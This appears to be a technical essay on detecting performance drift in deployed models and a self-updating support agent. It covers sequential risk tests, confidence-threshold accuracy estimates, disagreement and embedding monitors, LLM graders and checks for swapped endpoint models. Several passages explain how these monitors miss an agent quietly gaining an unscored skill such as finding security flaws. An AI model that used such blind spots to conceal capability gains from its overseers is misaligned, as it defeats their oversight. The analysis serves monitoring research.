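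To create shifts, they withheld part of each dataset during training and gradually added it back later. Across about 7,000 shifts on four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which puts the estimated errors directly into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict incomes in each US state from 2014 data, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% of its alarms false, while the simpler one detected 1%.

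The method has a weakness when the monitored system changes, which these experiments could not expose because their models stayed fixed. The second model's estimate depends only on the input, so if the mix of requests stays the same, the share above the threshold does too, whether the agent improves or declines. In this respect the method behaves like a population stability index on requests.

If the mix of requests changes, an improvement can even trigger an alarm for harm. Suppose 10% of requests are hard technical problems, and at launch the agent gets 90% of these wrong. The second model learns to flag them. The agent then learns to solve 90% of them, customers notice, and the share of hard problems doubles to 20%. The test's calculation assumes that wrong flags still make up one percentage point of all requests, as they did at launch. It subtracts that point from the 20% now flagged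 and, with enough data, gives an estimate that at least 19% of requests go badly, up from 9%. In fact, hard problems that the agent gets wrong now make up only 2% of requests. If the agent gets 5% of all other requests wrong throughout, its overall error rate has fallen from 13.5% to 6%.

The formal guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the share of cases with a high estimated error but a low true error never rises above its reference level. Here that share rises from 1% to 18%. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, and they argue that a large violation would require a shift aimed at exactly the cases that look hard but aren't. An agent that learns to solve hard problems produces such cases without any special shift in the inputs.

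*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) avoids the assumption by keeping a few true labels. Another model, such as a large language model, labels the many remaining cases, and the method uses the cases that people have labelled to correct that model's bias. For example, suppose the machine labels imply that 12% of 1,500 unchecked replies are wrong. On 100 checked replies, the machine labels imply 13%, but the true figure is 10%. The machine labels overstate the error rate by three points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9%. The method also adjusts how much weight the machine labels get. The estimate is unbiased however bad the machine labels are, but better labels make it more precise.

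Zhang and colleagues test the same hypotheses as Podkopaev and Ramdas and prove the same kind of guarantee. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per time step. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average risk passed the permitted level at about step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the version that used only the labelled questions. With the strongest labelling model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. On images with increasing noise, the risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only labelled data did so at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

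The gains in speed are modest, and in these comparisons Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%. An operator who insisted on 5% would have to wait longer. But when a system improves, the method has an advantage over one that uses only inputs. It estimates risk by scoring the answers the system actually gives, so the estimate follows the true risk down as well as up, although only a rise can trigger the alarm.

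### The mirror-image test

To test for improvement, an operator can reverse the hypotheses:

- H₀: R_T ≥ R_S − ε
- H₁: R_T < R_S − ε

The bounds change places as well. The operator computes L_S, a lower bound on the reference risk, and U_T, a time-uniform upper bound on the risk in deployment, and raises an alarm when

U_T < L_S − ε

Suppose an alarm occurs and both bounds are right. Then

R_T ≤ U_T < L_S − ε ≤ R_S − ε

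which contradicts H₀. So a false alarm again requires at least one wrong bound, and its probability is again at most δ_S + δ_T.

An operator can detect gains with the same software. If the loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1, replacing it with 1 − ℓ turns every fall in risk into an equal rise. When ℓ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, 1 − ℓ measures accuracy, so the original test raises an alarm when accuracy has increased by more than ε. An operator who wants both alarms can run both tests and give each half of the permitted false-alarm probability.

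Suppose the support agent has a 20% error rate on 1,000 labelled reference requests, with δ_S = 2.5% and a tolerance of five points. Hoeffding's inequality puts L_S at about 0.157, so U_T has to fall below 0.107. If the agent's true error rate is now 6.7%, that would take about 1,100 scored requests, assuming U_T is computed only once, also by Hoeffding's inequality and at the 2.5% level. A bound that must hold at every step needs more requests. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors need fewer, as Podkopaev and Ramdas found for their own test, and machine labels could reduce the number that people have to check.

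An alarm from this test would show that the error rate had fallen, but not why. The agent may have improved, or users may have sent many more easy billing questions. Testing each type of request separately would remove much of this ambiguity, but each test would have less data. The operator could also give the agent the same stored requests every month, so that any change in the score beyond chance must come from the agent.

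Alarms for improvement are more useful for some systems than others. There is usually nothing to repair when a fixed model's error rate falls, so the argument about needless alarms is convincing there. But if an agent that writes its own notes improves sharply without anyone planning it, the operator has a reason to find out what it has learned. That reason is weaker if gains on scored tasks are a poor guide to performance on other tasks, or if the scores are already close to their ceiling.

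### Why the reversed test still covers only monitored tasks

The mirror-image test, like the original, depends on R_T, an average over scored customer requests. No customer asks the model to find security flaws, so this average, like accuracy on live traffic, gives that skill no weight. If only that skill improved, the probability of an alarm would still be at most δ_S + δ_T.

A few such requests would hardly change this. If one scored request in a thousand asked for a security flaw, and the agent went from always failing to always succeeding, R_T would fall by 0.1 percentage points, one-fiftieth of the tolerance in the example. And if the loss function ℓ measures only whether a reply solved the customer's problem, a reply that also explains how to break into the software scores the same as one that doesn't.

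To detect the new skill with these methods, the operator would have to give the agent security tasks and score the results. The original test would not need to be reversed. The operator would set ℓ to 1 whenever the agent finds a flaw, so that success counts as the loss, and the test would raise an alarm when the success rate rose by more than ε. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit instead of a comparison with the reference, so the test could raise an alarm once the success rate was demonstrably above 5%. The test can therefore detect gains as well as decay, but only on tasks the operator has thought to score.

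## Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy on unlabelled data from the model's own confidence. These estimates can change when the model does, unlike those of Amoukou and colleagues, which use only the requests. Confident answers are right more often than less confident ones, and average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses that tendency. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed ATC for classifiers, which choose each answer from a fixed list.

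### A threshold on confidence

Suppose the support agent also sorts incoming requests among ten departments and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each choice. The operator has 1,000 requests for which staff have recorded the right department. ATC then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the labelled requests and count its errors. Here it gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the same share of labelled requests, 20%, has a confidence below t. Say this is 0.70.
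3. On new requests without labels, report the share with a confidence of at least t as the accuracy. If 26% fall below 0.70, the estimate is 74%.

In symbols, with s(f(x)) for the confidence score,

share of labelled examples with s(f(x)) < t = error rate on labelled examples

estimated accuracy = share of new examples with s(f(x)) ≥ t

Garg and colleagues try two scores, the probability of the model's most likely answer and negative entropy. Negative entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one answer and lower when the model spreads it over several.

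Some right answers fall below the threshold, and some wrong ones fall above it. Of the 200 labelled requests below 0.70, perhaps 120 are wrong and 80 are right. The other 80 of the 200 wrong answers must then be above the threshold, so these two groups of 80 cancel out. The estimate stays accurate on new data as long as the two groups stay equal in size. Garg and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that this holds when a misleading cue becomes more or less common, but that ATC overestimates accuracy when the clearest cases disappear.

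An ATC estimate can rise as well as fall, for instance when customers send more requests that are easy to sort, but its users tend to act only on falls. *REFIT* (2026), a method for correcting for misplaced wearable sensors, uses ATC to check the correction and prompts the user to move the sensor if the estimate is below the required accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines several confidence signals and tests whether estimated accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin. It returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so an operator can't tell a large gain from no change.

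### How large the errors were

Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on standard datasets and applied them to shifted versions, including photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, satellite images from later years and other regions, and product reviews by new reviewers. In the hardest tests, the new images showed subtypes of each class absent from training.

They compared ATC with four older methods. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate. Another starts from the known accuracy and adjusts it by the change in average confidence. A third gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new data. The last trains two copies of the model with different random seeds and uses the share of answers on which they agree as the estimate. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC with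 negative entropy and for the best of the four older methods.

| New data | ATC | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: newly collected photographs and sketches | 0.8 | 5.8 (change in confidence) |
| CIFAR-10: corrupted images | 3.9 | 6.6 (two copies) |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 1.6 | 2.3 (change in confidence) |
| Online comments, by demographic group mentioned | 7.1 | 10.8 (re-weighting) |
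| Living-17: unseen subtypes | 11.4 | 23.5 (two copies) |
| Nonliving-26: unseen subtypes | 18.3 | 29.3 (change in confidence) |

These were strong results in 2022, although an error of 18 points would hide most changes that an operator cares about. Other measures have since outperformed ATC on images. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared twelve measures and found that the best generally combined confidence with how widely the predictions were spread across the classes.

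ATC also works to some extent on language models. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) fitted it on up to four of ten mathematics and science benchmarks and estimated the accuracy of nine models on the rest. They tried 17 scores computed from the probabilities of the words a model generates. The median error was 8 points with the best score and 20 with the worst.

### The same data, different accuracies

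Suppose a clinic's model predicts flu for every patient who coughs. In the labelled data, half the patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% cough, and of those without it, 30% do. The model is therefore right 80% of the time, and 60% of patients cough.

Later, only 42% of patients cough. Perhaps flu has become rarer, while people with and without it cough as often as before. Then 20% of patients have flu, and the accuracy is

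0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%

Or perhaps fewer coughing patients come in, but a cough indicates flu as often as before, in 75% of cases. Among patients who don't cough, 87.5% are free of flu, so the accuracy is

0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.875 ≈ 82%

The first case is label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes, and the second is covariate shift, a narrow sense of input drift. Accuracy has fallen in one and risen in the other, although the labelled data and the new unlabelled data are the same in both. A method that estimates accuracy correctly in the first case must therefore get the second wrong.

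Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine its accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) for the new data. Every method, including ATC, therefore relies on such an assumption. If the software company shortens its refund period, the agent may keep giving the same answers with the same confidence. Its accuracy falls, but no estimate that uses only labelled old data and unlabelled new data can show the drop.

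*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a wrong assumption about what has changed can distort a performance estimate. The experiment used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The researchers simulated a fall in recorded listening either by including more people who listened less or by setting half the records to zero, as a failed database join might. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Re-weighting assumes that the mix of subscribers has changed, while optimal transport, which matches new records to labelled old ones, assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

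| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Re-weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when its assumption holds, but when the assumption fails, its estimate is less accurate than assuming that performance hasn't changed.

More unlabelled data would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) proves this for prediction sets, in which a classifier returns every plausible answer, such as "billing or accounts". The sets must contain the right answer for, say, 90% of the requests in every class. The proof constructs two situations with the same labelled old data and the same new inputs, but with different hidden labels for some of those inputs. Any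 label-free method that meets the requirement in both must return needlessly large sets in one of them. A larger unlabelled sample would not show which situation holds, because the inputs are the same in both.

A sample of labelled new data resolves the ambiguity. The number of labels needed per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, and halving the permitted error in the thresholds roughly quadruples it. With ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' formula requires at least 57 labels per class before the procedure returns a usable threshold for every class. They stress that label-free methods can still work when something is known about the shift. Their theorem concerns prediction sets, but the same information is missing when estimating accuracy without labels.

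### When the model changes instead of the data

All of this assumes a fixed classifier, as Garg and colleagues state. If the classifier changes, ATC can fail even when the requests and the right answers stay the same, because its threshold was fitted to the old classifier's confidence.

Suppose the developer releases an update that sends every request to the same department as before but with more confidence. For simplicity, assume that each request has two plausible departments and that the update doubles the log-odds of the preferred one. A confidence of 0.61 then becomes 0.71, above the threshold of 0.70. If half of the requests that were below the threshold now exceed it, 10% remain below, and the estimate rises from 80% to 90% even though no answer has changed.

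A different update might produce a model that answers 90% of requests correctly but with lower confidence, so that its confidence is below 0.70 on 25% of requests. The estimated accuracy is then 75%, and the operator sees a five-point decline even though accuracy rose by ten points.

| Version | True accuracy | Share below 0.70 | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Same answers, more confident | 80% | 10% | 90% |
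| More accurate, more cautious | 90% | 25% | 75% |

These numbers are invented, but training often changes confidence by this much or more. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested language models on 22,267 factual questions before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in one model and from 0.018 to 0.262 in another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that such training can worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy.

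Whether fine-tuning makes confidence too high or too low can depend on the score used. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning tended to make probability-based scores overconfident, while other scores either kept pace with quality or became too cautious. A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated, either. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading language models to state their confidence, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

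ATC can still work when a model is poorly calibrated, because the threshold adjusts for consistent overconfidence. Errors arise when the model's confidence changes after the operator has set the threshold. It is unclear how large these errors are in practice. Garg and colleagues kept the model fixed within each experiment, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro fitted their estimators separately for each model, so neither team measured how an old threshold performs on a new version.

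### Refitting the threshold

The remedy is to run the updated model on labelled requests and choose the threshold again. The overconfident update still gets 20% of them wrong, so the threshold moves up to about 0.84, where 20% of requests again fall below it, and the estimate returns to 80%. For the cautious update, the threshold moves down until only 10% of requests fall below it, and the estimate becomes 90%.

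Old labelled requests can be reused if their answers are still correct and the system hasn't learned from them. The support agent may have learned from them if its notes contain the old cases. It could then answer them from memory, and both its score and the new threshold would be too favourable for requests it has never seen. Labelling new requests avoids this and also accounts for changes such as the shorter refund period.

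Refitting still requires an assumption about the next shift. Guaranteeing a precise estimate also takes a fair number of labels. For new data from the same distribution, the error bound that Garg and colleagues proved is about 9 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 3 with 10,000, at 95% confidence. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the bound is too wide to confirm a modest gain.

The repair also lasts only until the model changes again. That may be months for a classifier with scheduled releases, but an agent that adds a note after every technical case may change daily. The operator can also measure accuracy directly with the labels used for refitting. If the updated model gets 90% of the labelled requests right, the operator has detected the gain before calculating any threshold, and ATC only extends that result to later, unlabelled traffic.

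Labels play a similar role when one language model judges whether a new version of another model gives better replies than the old version. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), simulated judges kept their accuracy but gave probabilities that were too high, too low or biased towards one version. The paper's method, which refits those probabilities, needed fewer labels than any of the six alternatives in 189 of 320 combinations of conditions.

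*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) presents an evaluator that is meant to work without target labels, even on unseen models. It estimates performance by comparing the model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on the new, unlabelled data. This might avoid refitting after every update, but the impossibility result still applies. If the right answers change but the evaluator's inputs don't, its estimate stays the same.

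### Why an unmeasured task has no estimate

The operator could not complete the first step of ATC for the support agent's skill at finding security flaws. The threshold depends on an error rate, and measuring that rate requires security tasks with checked results. If the operator reused the threshold from department sorting, they would be assuming that a confidence of 0.70 is equally informative in both tasks.

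That assumption is risky even between related tasks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained small models to predict from word probabilities whether an answer was correct. When they used labels from a single mathematics or science benchmark, the median error on the others was 20 to 27 points, depending on the language model. With labels from four benchmarks, it fell to between 6 and 16 points. These results don't suggest that labels from sorting requests would give a useful estimate of accuracy at finding security flaws.

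ATC also needs a defined set of answers. The probabilities of the ten departments add up to one, so the highest measures the model's confidence in its choice. A report of a security flaw is free text, and the model could word the same finding in thousands of ways, so each wording may have a low probability even if the model's confidence in the finding is high. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could still score free-form solutions because each question had a reference answer, and a second language model compared the result with it. An unknown flaw has no reference answer, so somebody would have to test whether the attack works.

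Finally, the operator needs a confidence score. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most closed models, such as GPT-5, do not reveal their probabilities, so it asks models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 instead. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro say most services provide probabilities for the most likely words, so access depends on the provider. A five-point rating works poorly with ATC because a threshold can split the examples at only four places, and the share below it will rarely match the error rate.

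### Detectors based on uncertainty and disagreement

An operator may not need an accuracy figure, only a warning that something has changed. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, presented at a 2025 conference, monitor how much probability a classifier withholds from the right answer:

u = 1 − (probability assigned to the right answer)

This index can change before the error rate does. If a classifier's error rate stays at 10% but the probability it typically assigns to the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, u shifts clearly. The detector sorts the values of u into bins and compares two periods with a chi-square test, so it could react to such a change. As with ADWIN, the alarm doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse, and an update that only inflated confidence could also trigger it.

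The formula requires the right answer, so this detector still needs labels. Lu and colleagues tested it by retraining a classifier after each alarm and measuring the resulting accuracy. With classifiers that also learned continuously, it ranked first in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven older detectors. This supports using it to decide when to retrain, but they did not test whether it could identify a gain.

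Disagreement between models can be used to detect drift without labels. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (May 2026), Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues start with a group of 100 small models. They divide recent data into two windows and train a copy of the group on each, using the group's own predictions as labels, with some deliberately reversed. They then compare how much the members disagree after training on each window. The test responds to any significant difference, so the alarm doesn't indicate the direction of the change.

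The method worked reasonably well with small neural networks but poorly with decision trees. After abrupt changes in one artificial stream, it took an average of 490 examples to detect the change with networks and raised no false alarms, compared with 2,000 examples and 18 false alarms with trees. A detector with access to the true errors took only 61 examples and raised two false alarms. Sá Neves and colleagues suggest that the trees adapt too rigidly for their disagreement to be informative.

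Other disagreement monitors detect only decline. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate slight variants of a model's final layer and record the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the model. They raise an alarm only when this rate is unusually high compared with reference data, so a fall in disagreement never triggers one. They designed the method to ignore harmless shifts.

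Agreement is also weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that two judges who give different answers can't both be entirely right, whereas judges who agree completely could have any score. His alarms use such contradictions to show that at least one judge has fallen below a minimum grade. Models that came to agree because they all improved would produce no such contradiction.

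Comparing the old version of a system with the new one is more useful for detecting system change. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from a simple fact: where both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. If they differ on a share ρ of requests, then

|change in accuracy| ≤ ρ

If the versions differ on 3% of answers, the operator knows without labels that accuracy has changed by at most three points. If they differ on 10%, a classifier that was 80% accurate could now be anywhere from 70% to 90% accurate. The operator needs labels to tell whether accuracy rose or fell, but only for requests on which the versions disagree. Audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic at random.

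Balachandran's procedure has two possible verdicts, "regression" and "no regression" beyond a tolerance, so a large improvement gets the same verdict as an update that changes almost nothing. An operator could easily add a third verdict for improvements, since the procedure already estimates the difference between the two error rates.

The operator could also run both versions on stored security tasks that nobody has scored. A high rate of disagreement would at least show that the agent now handles them differently. But the bound on accuracy applies to answers that a program can compare exactly, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text that needs a judge. Two versions of the support agent would word almost every reply differently, so ρ would be close to 1 even if the replies meant the same thing. For free text, the operator needs a way to measure how similar two replies are in meaning.

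## Embedding and text-similarity monitors on language models

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and places texts with similar meanings close together. Two replies that both tell a customer to restart the app should therefore have similar embeddings even if they share few words. To look for drift, an operator embeds a reference window of texts and a recent window, then compares the two sets of embeddings.

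The simplest comparison uses centroids, the average embedding in each window. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, describes a version that measures the straight-line distance between the two centroids. This takes little compute, but very different sets of texts can share a centroid. Suppose an embedding were a single number for how detailed a reply is. At launch, half of the support agent's replies are terse, at −1, and half are exhaustive, at 1. Later, all are moderately detailed, at 0. The centroid is 0 in both periods, even though every reply has changed.

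### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test compares the whole distributions. A common choice for embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen class. In practice, analysts usually calculate its square:

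MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are drawn independently from the reference texts, y and y′ from the recent ones, and E is the average over these draws. The kernel k scores how similar two texts are. If the two windows come from the same distribution, texts are as similar across the windows as within them, and the terms cancel to zero.

With the Gaussian kernel, k is 1 for identical embeddings and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. In the example of the terse and exhaustive replies, a kernel of width 1 gives a similarity of 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. The average similarity is 0.568 within the reference window, 1 within the recent window and 0.607 between them, so

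MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.35

and the test can register a change that the centroids miss. If k is instead the dot product of the two embeddings, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the centroids, so the centroid comparison is a special case of MMD.

The operator can set the alarm threshold with a permutation test, which pools the texts, randomly splits them into two new groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. If the original MMD² exceeds 95% of the recalculated values, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

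The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. According to *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008), the class of functions must be rich enough that MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but restricted enough that estimates converge quickly. Even a kernel that meets the first condition may miss a subtle change in a small sample. *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* therefore tests measures of the embeddings' geometric shape on drifts constructed to leave the centroid exactly or nearly in place.

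### Prompts, everyday replies and fixed prompts

An operator can apply these methods to three kinds of text, and a system change affects each differently.

| Texts compared | When a system change can raise an alarm | What else can raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' prompts | Only once customers ask for different things | Marketing, seasons, faults in the product |
| Everyday replies | As soon as enough replies change | Any shift in what customers ask |
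| Replies to a fixed set of prompts | As soon as the change affects those replies | Changes in settings, software or hardware |

*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) uses MMD with a Gaussian kernel to find input drift. Applied to prompts, this method misses changes in the agent because, like a population stability index on requests, it measures only the inputs. Applied to everyday replies, it can raise an alarm when the agent hasn't changed, for example when a price rise brings in more billing questions.

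Fixed prompts remove that ambiguity, although an alarm may still come from how the provider runs the system. Fixed prompts can also miss changes on other requests, which is one reason to follow Abbas and colleagues' recommendation to test each update on a fresh set of shifted requests as well as a persistent set.

None of these comparisons shows whether competence rose or fell. Swapping the reference and recent texts leaves MMD² unchanged. The vector from one centroid to the other has a direction, perhaps towards longer or more technical text, but it does not show whether answers became more correct. A reply that promises a refund in 5 days and one that promises it in 50 may have nearly the same embedding, even if only one is correct.

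Even a kernel based on correctness does not distinguish gains from losses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) mentions a kernel that uses only whether an automated checker accepts each answer. For a single prompt, MMD² with this kernel is the squared difference in accuracy, which is 0.04 whether accuracy rises from 60% to 80% or falls from 80% to 60%. The operator can find the direction by comparing the two accuracies, but only if the task has a checker.

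### Stable replies and falling accuracy

Without a way to check answers, an operator might hope that some property of the text, such as the consistency of the replies, tracks the model's competence. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested several such signals in conversations where the model's accuracy fell.

The first experiment split each of 48 mathematics problems into four to nine pieces of information and revealed one piece per turn. Three models attempted each problem twice, once with their own earlier replies in the conversation and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies cut the success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's rate dropped from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

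The second experiment used 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory volumes and project milestones. At every turn the user reported events, such as a delivery, and asked a question whose answer a program could calculate. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 dialogues. When the models saw the full conversation, the accuracy of all three fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. When they instead received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, their accuracy over the whole dialogue was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

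Şenol computed three signals that need no right answers:

- **Consistency:** how often repeated answers to the same prompt agree.
- **Coherence:** how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the step before, as judged by another model.
- **Stability:** how similar the reasoning is across repeated replies, measured with BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words.

Of the three signals, stability is the closest to an embedding monitor, and it moved in the wrong direction. The table gives averages from the long dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, the only model for which Şenol had complete data on all three.

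| Measure | Early in the dialogue | Late in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, it rose while accuracy halved. Coherence barely changed here. GPT-4o-mini's coherence and stability both rose as accuracy fell in a replay of the mathematics problems, which switched partway from sessions without the model's earlier replies to sessions with them. A plausible reason is that a model that has recorded the wrong number of crates in a warehouse can reason from that number without contradicting itself, and in much the same words every time.

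Şenol then evaluated in three ways whether drift detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, could have given a warning. One evaluation covered the initial collapse, which began at the first turn and was largely over by turn 20. No detector had a reference window of normal behaviour by then, so none could compare the collapse with anything.

Another evaluation concerned changes in difficulty that Şenol had scheduled in advance. It also used dialogues with the correct state summary, so that the collapse would not interfere. A detector had to respond to a change within 33 turns and give no signal when the difficulty was constant. For Llama-3 70B, a rule based on coherence signalled in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a scheduled change, but also in 6 of the 12 without one. For Gemma 3 12B, it signalled in 16 of the 18 with a change and 3 of the 12 without.

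The remaining evaluation tested whether a signal raised an alarm before a detector with access to the right answers, and whether that lead held across models. In a later analysis with an improved detector, coherence raised an alarm first in three of the five GPT-4o-mini dialogues where both did, but in neither of the two for Llama-3 70B and one of the seven for Gemma 3 12B. No signal passed any of the three evaluations.

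Part of the problem was too little data. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 80% and the detector averages 20 answers, a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 24 points. Pooling 18 dialogues lowers this to about 5 points. Under the same assumptions as the single check, a gain from 60% would have to be about 25 points to be detected as reliably. These figures are for accuracy itself, though, and more data would not correct a signal that moves in the wrong direction.

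GPT-4o-mini shows that stability need not follow competence, since an operator who took its rising stability for improvement would have been badly wrong. Şenol points out that a two-sided monitor would have registered the change, but the direction of the change would not have indicated whether the answers were correct. However, the experiments tested a decline in accuracy. In one schedule the questions became easier again and accuracy recovered, but no model had learned anything. Whether stability would rise, fall or stay the same as an agent gained a real skill remains untested. The models were also fairly weak by late 2026 standards, partly because the design needs questions that a model sometimes gets wrong. Gemma 4 31B was excluded because it did too well even on the hardest questions.

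### When a language model grades the replies

A monitor that grades outputs can distinguish improvement from decline. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor at the retailer Target in which OpenAI's o3 scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. They compared it with embedding similarity on 421 human-labelled product pairs. With its original prompt, o3 scored a bad recommendation lower than a good one about 87% of the time, compared with 79% and 76% for two embedding methods.

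The average score depends on the grader as well as the system. If g is the grader, the operator tracks the average of g(f(x)), and a change in g can look exactly like a change in f. Nesen and colleagues worry that a provider might change the model behind the grader without notice. They didn't measure such a change, but they show that a grader can be fragile. When they applied a prompt tuned for o3 to GPT-5, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 84% to 53%, barely better than guessing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 86% to 67%.

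Their drift module keeps a history of average scores and applies these rules, along with similar ones for the share of low scores:

| Comparison | Fall in average score | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest run against the past 7 days | Warning at 1.5 points, critical alert at 2.5 | "Suspicious rise" at 2.0 points |
| Past 7 days against the past 30 | Warning at 1.0 point, critical alert at 2.0 | No alert |

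Nesen and colleagues explain that a sudden rise in a stable monitor is more likely to be a data problem than a real improvement. That assumption is sensible for a shop's recommendations, but with an agent that learns, someone could mistake a real gain for a data problem and send it to the team that repairs data feeds. Neither comparison would trigger an alert for a slow gain, such as the support agent's average score rising from 5 to 8 at half a point per week.

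To tell changes in the grader from changes in the system, the operator can store some old replies and have the grader score them again periodically. Suppose the agent's average rises from 6.0 to 7.5. If the stored replies' average also rises from 6.0 to 7.5, the grader has probably become more lenient. If it stays at 6.0, the new replies differ from the old ones because either the agent or the questions changed. Nesen and colleagues intend their drift module to complement this re-scoring, since it can catch changes between checks. They chose the alert thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly the module detects a change or how often it raises a false alert.

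### Tests for a silently replaced model

Operators often reach both the grader and the model behind their own product through an endpoint, an address where a provider runs the model. The endpoint's name does not guarantee which model runs there. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed between two tests run two months apart under the same name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 unofficial resellers and found evidence that some served a different model from the one they advertised.

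A two-sample test on replies to fixed prompts can often detect such changes. Gao and colleagues sent 25 prompts about ten times each and compared the replies using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word), so it needs no embedding model. In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77%. In 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published.

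The method has had mixed results elsewhere. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method's statistical power stayed below 20% when a compressed version of a smaller model replaced the original. It also found large distances between copies of the same model run on different software, so the method can raise an alarm when nobody has swapped the model.

Later tests were cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied to their enquiries but would not share details, and two others did not reply.

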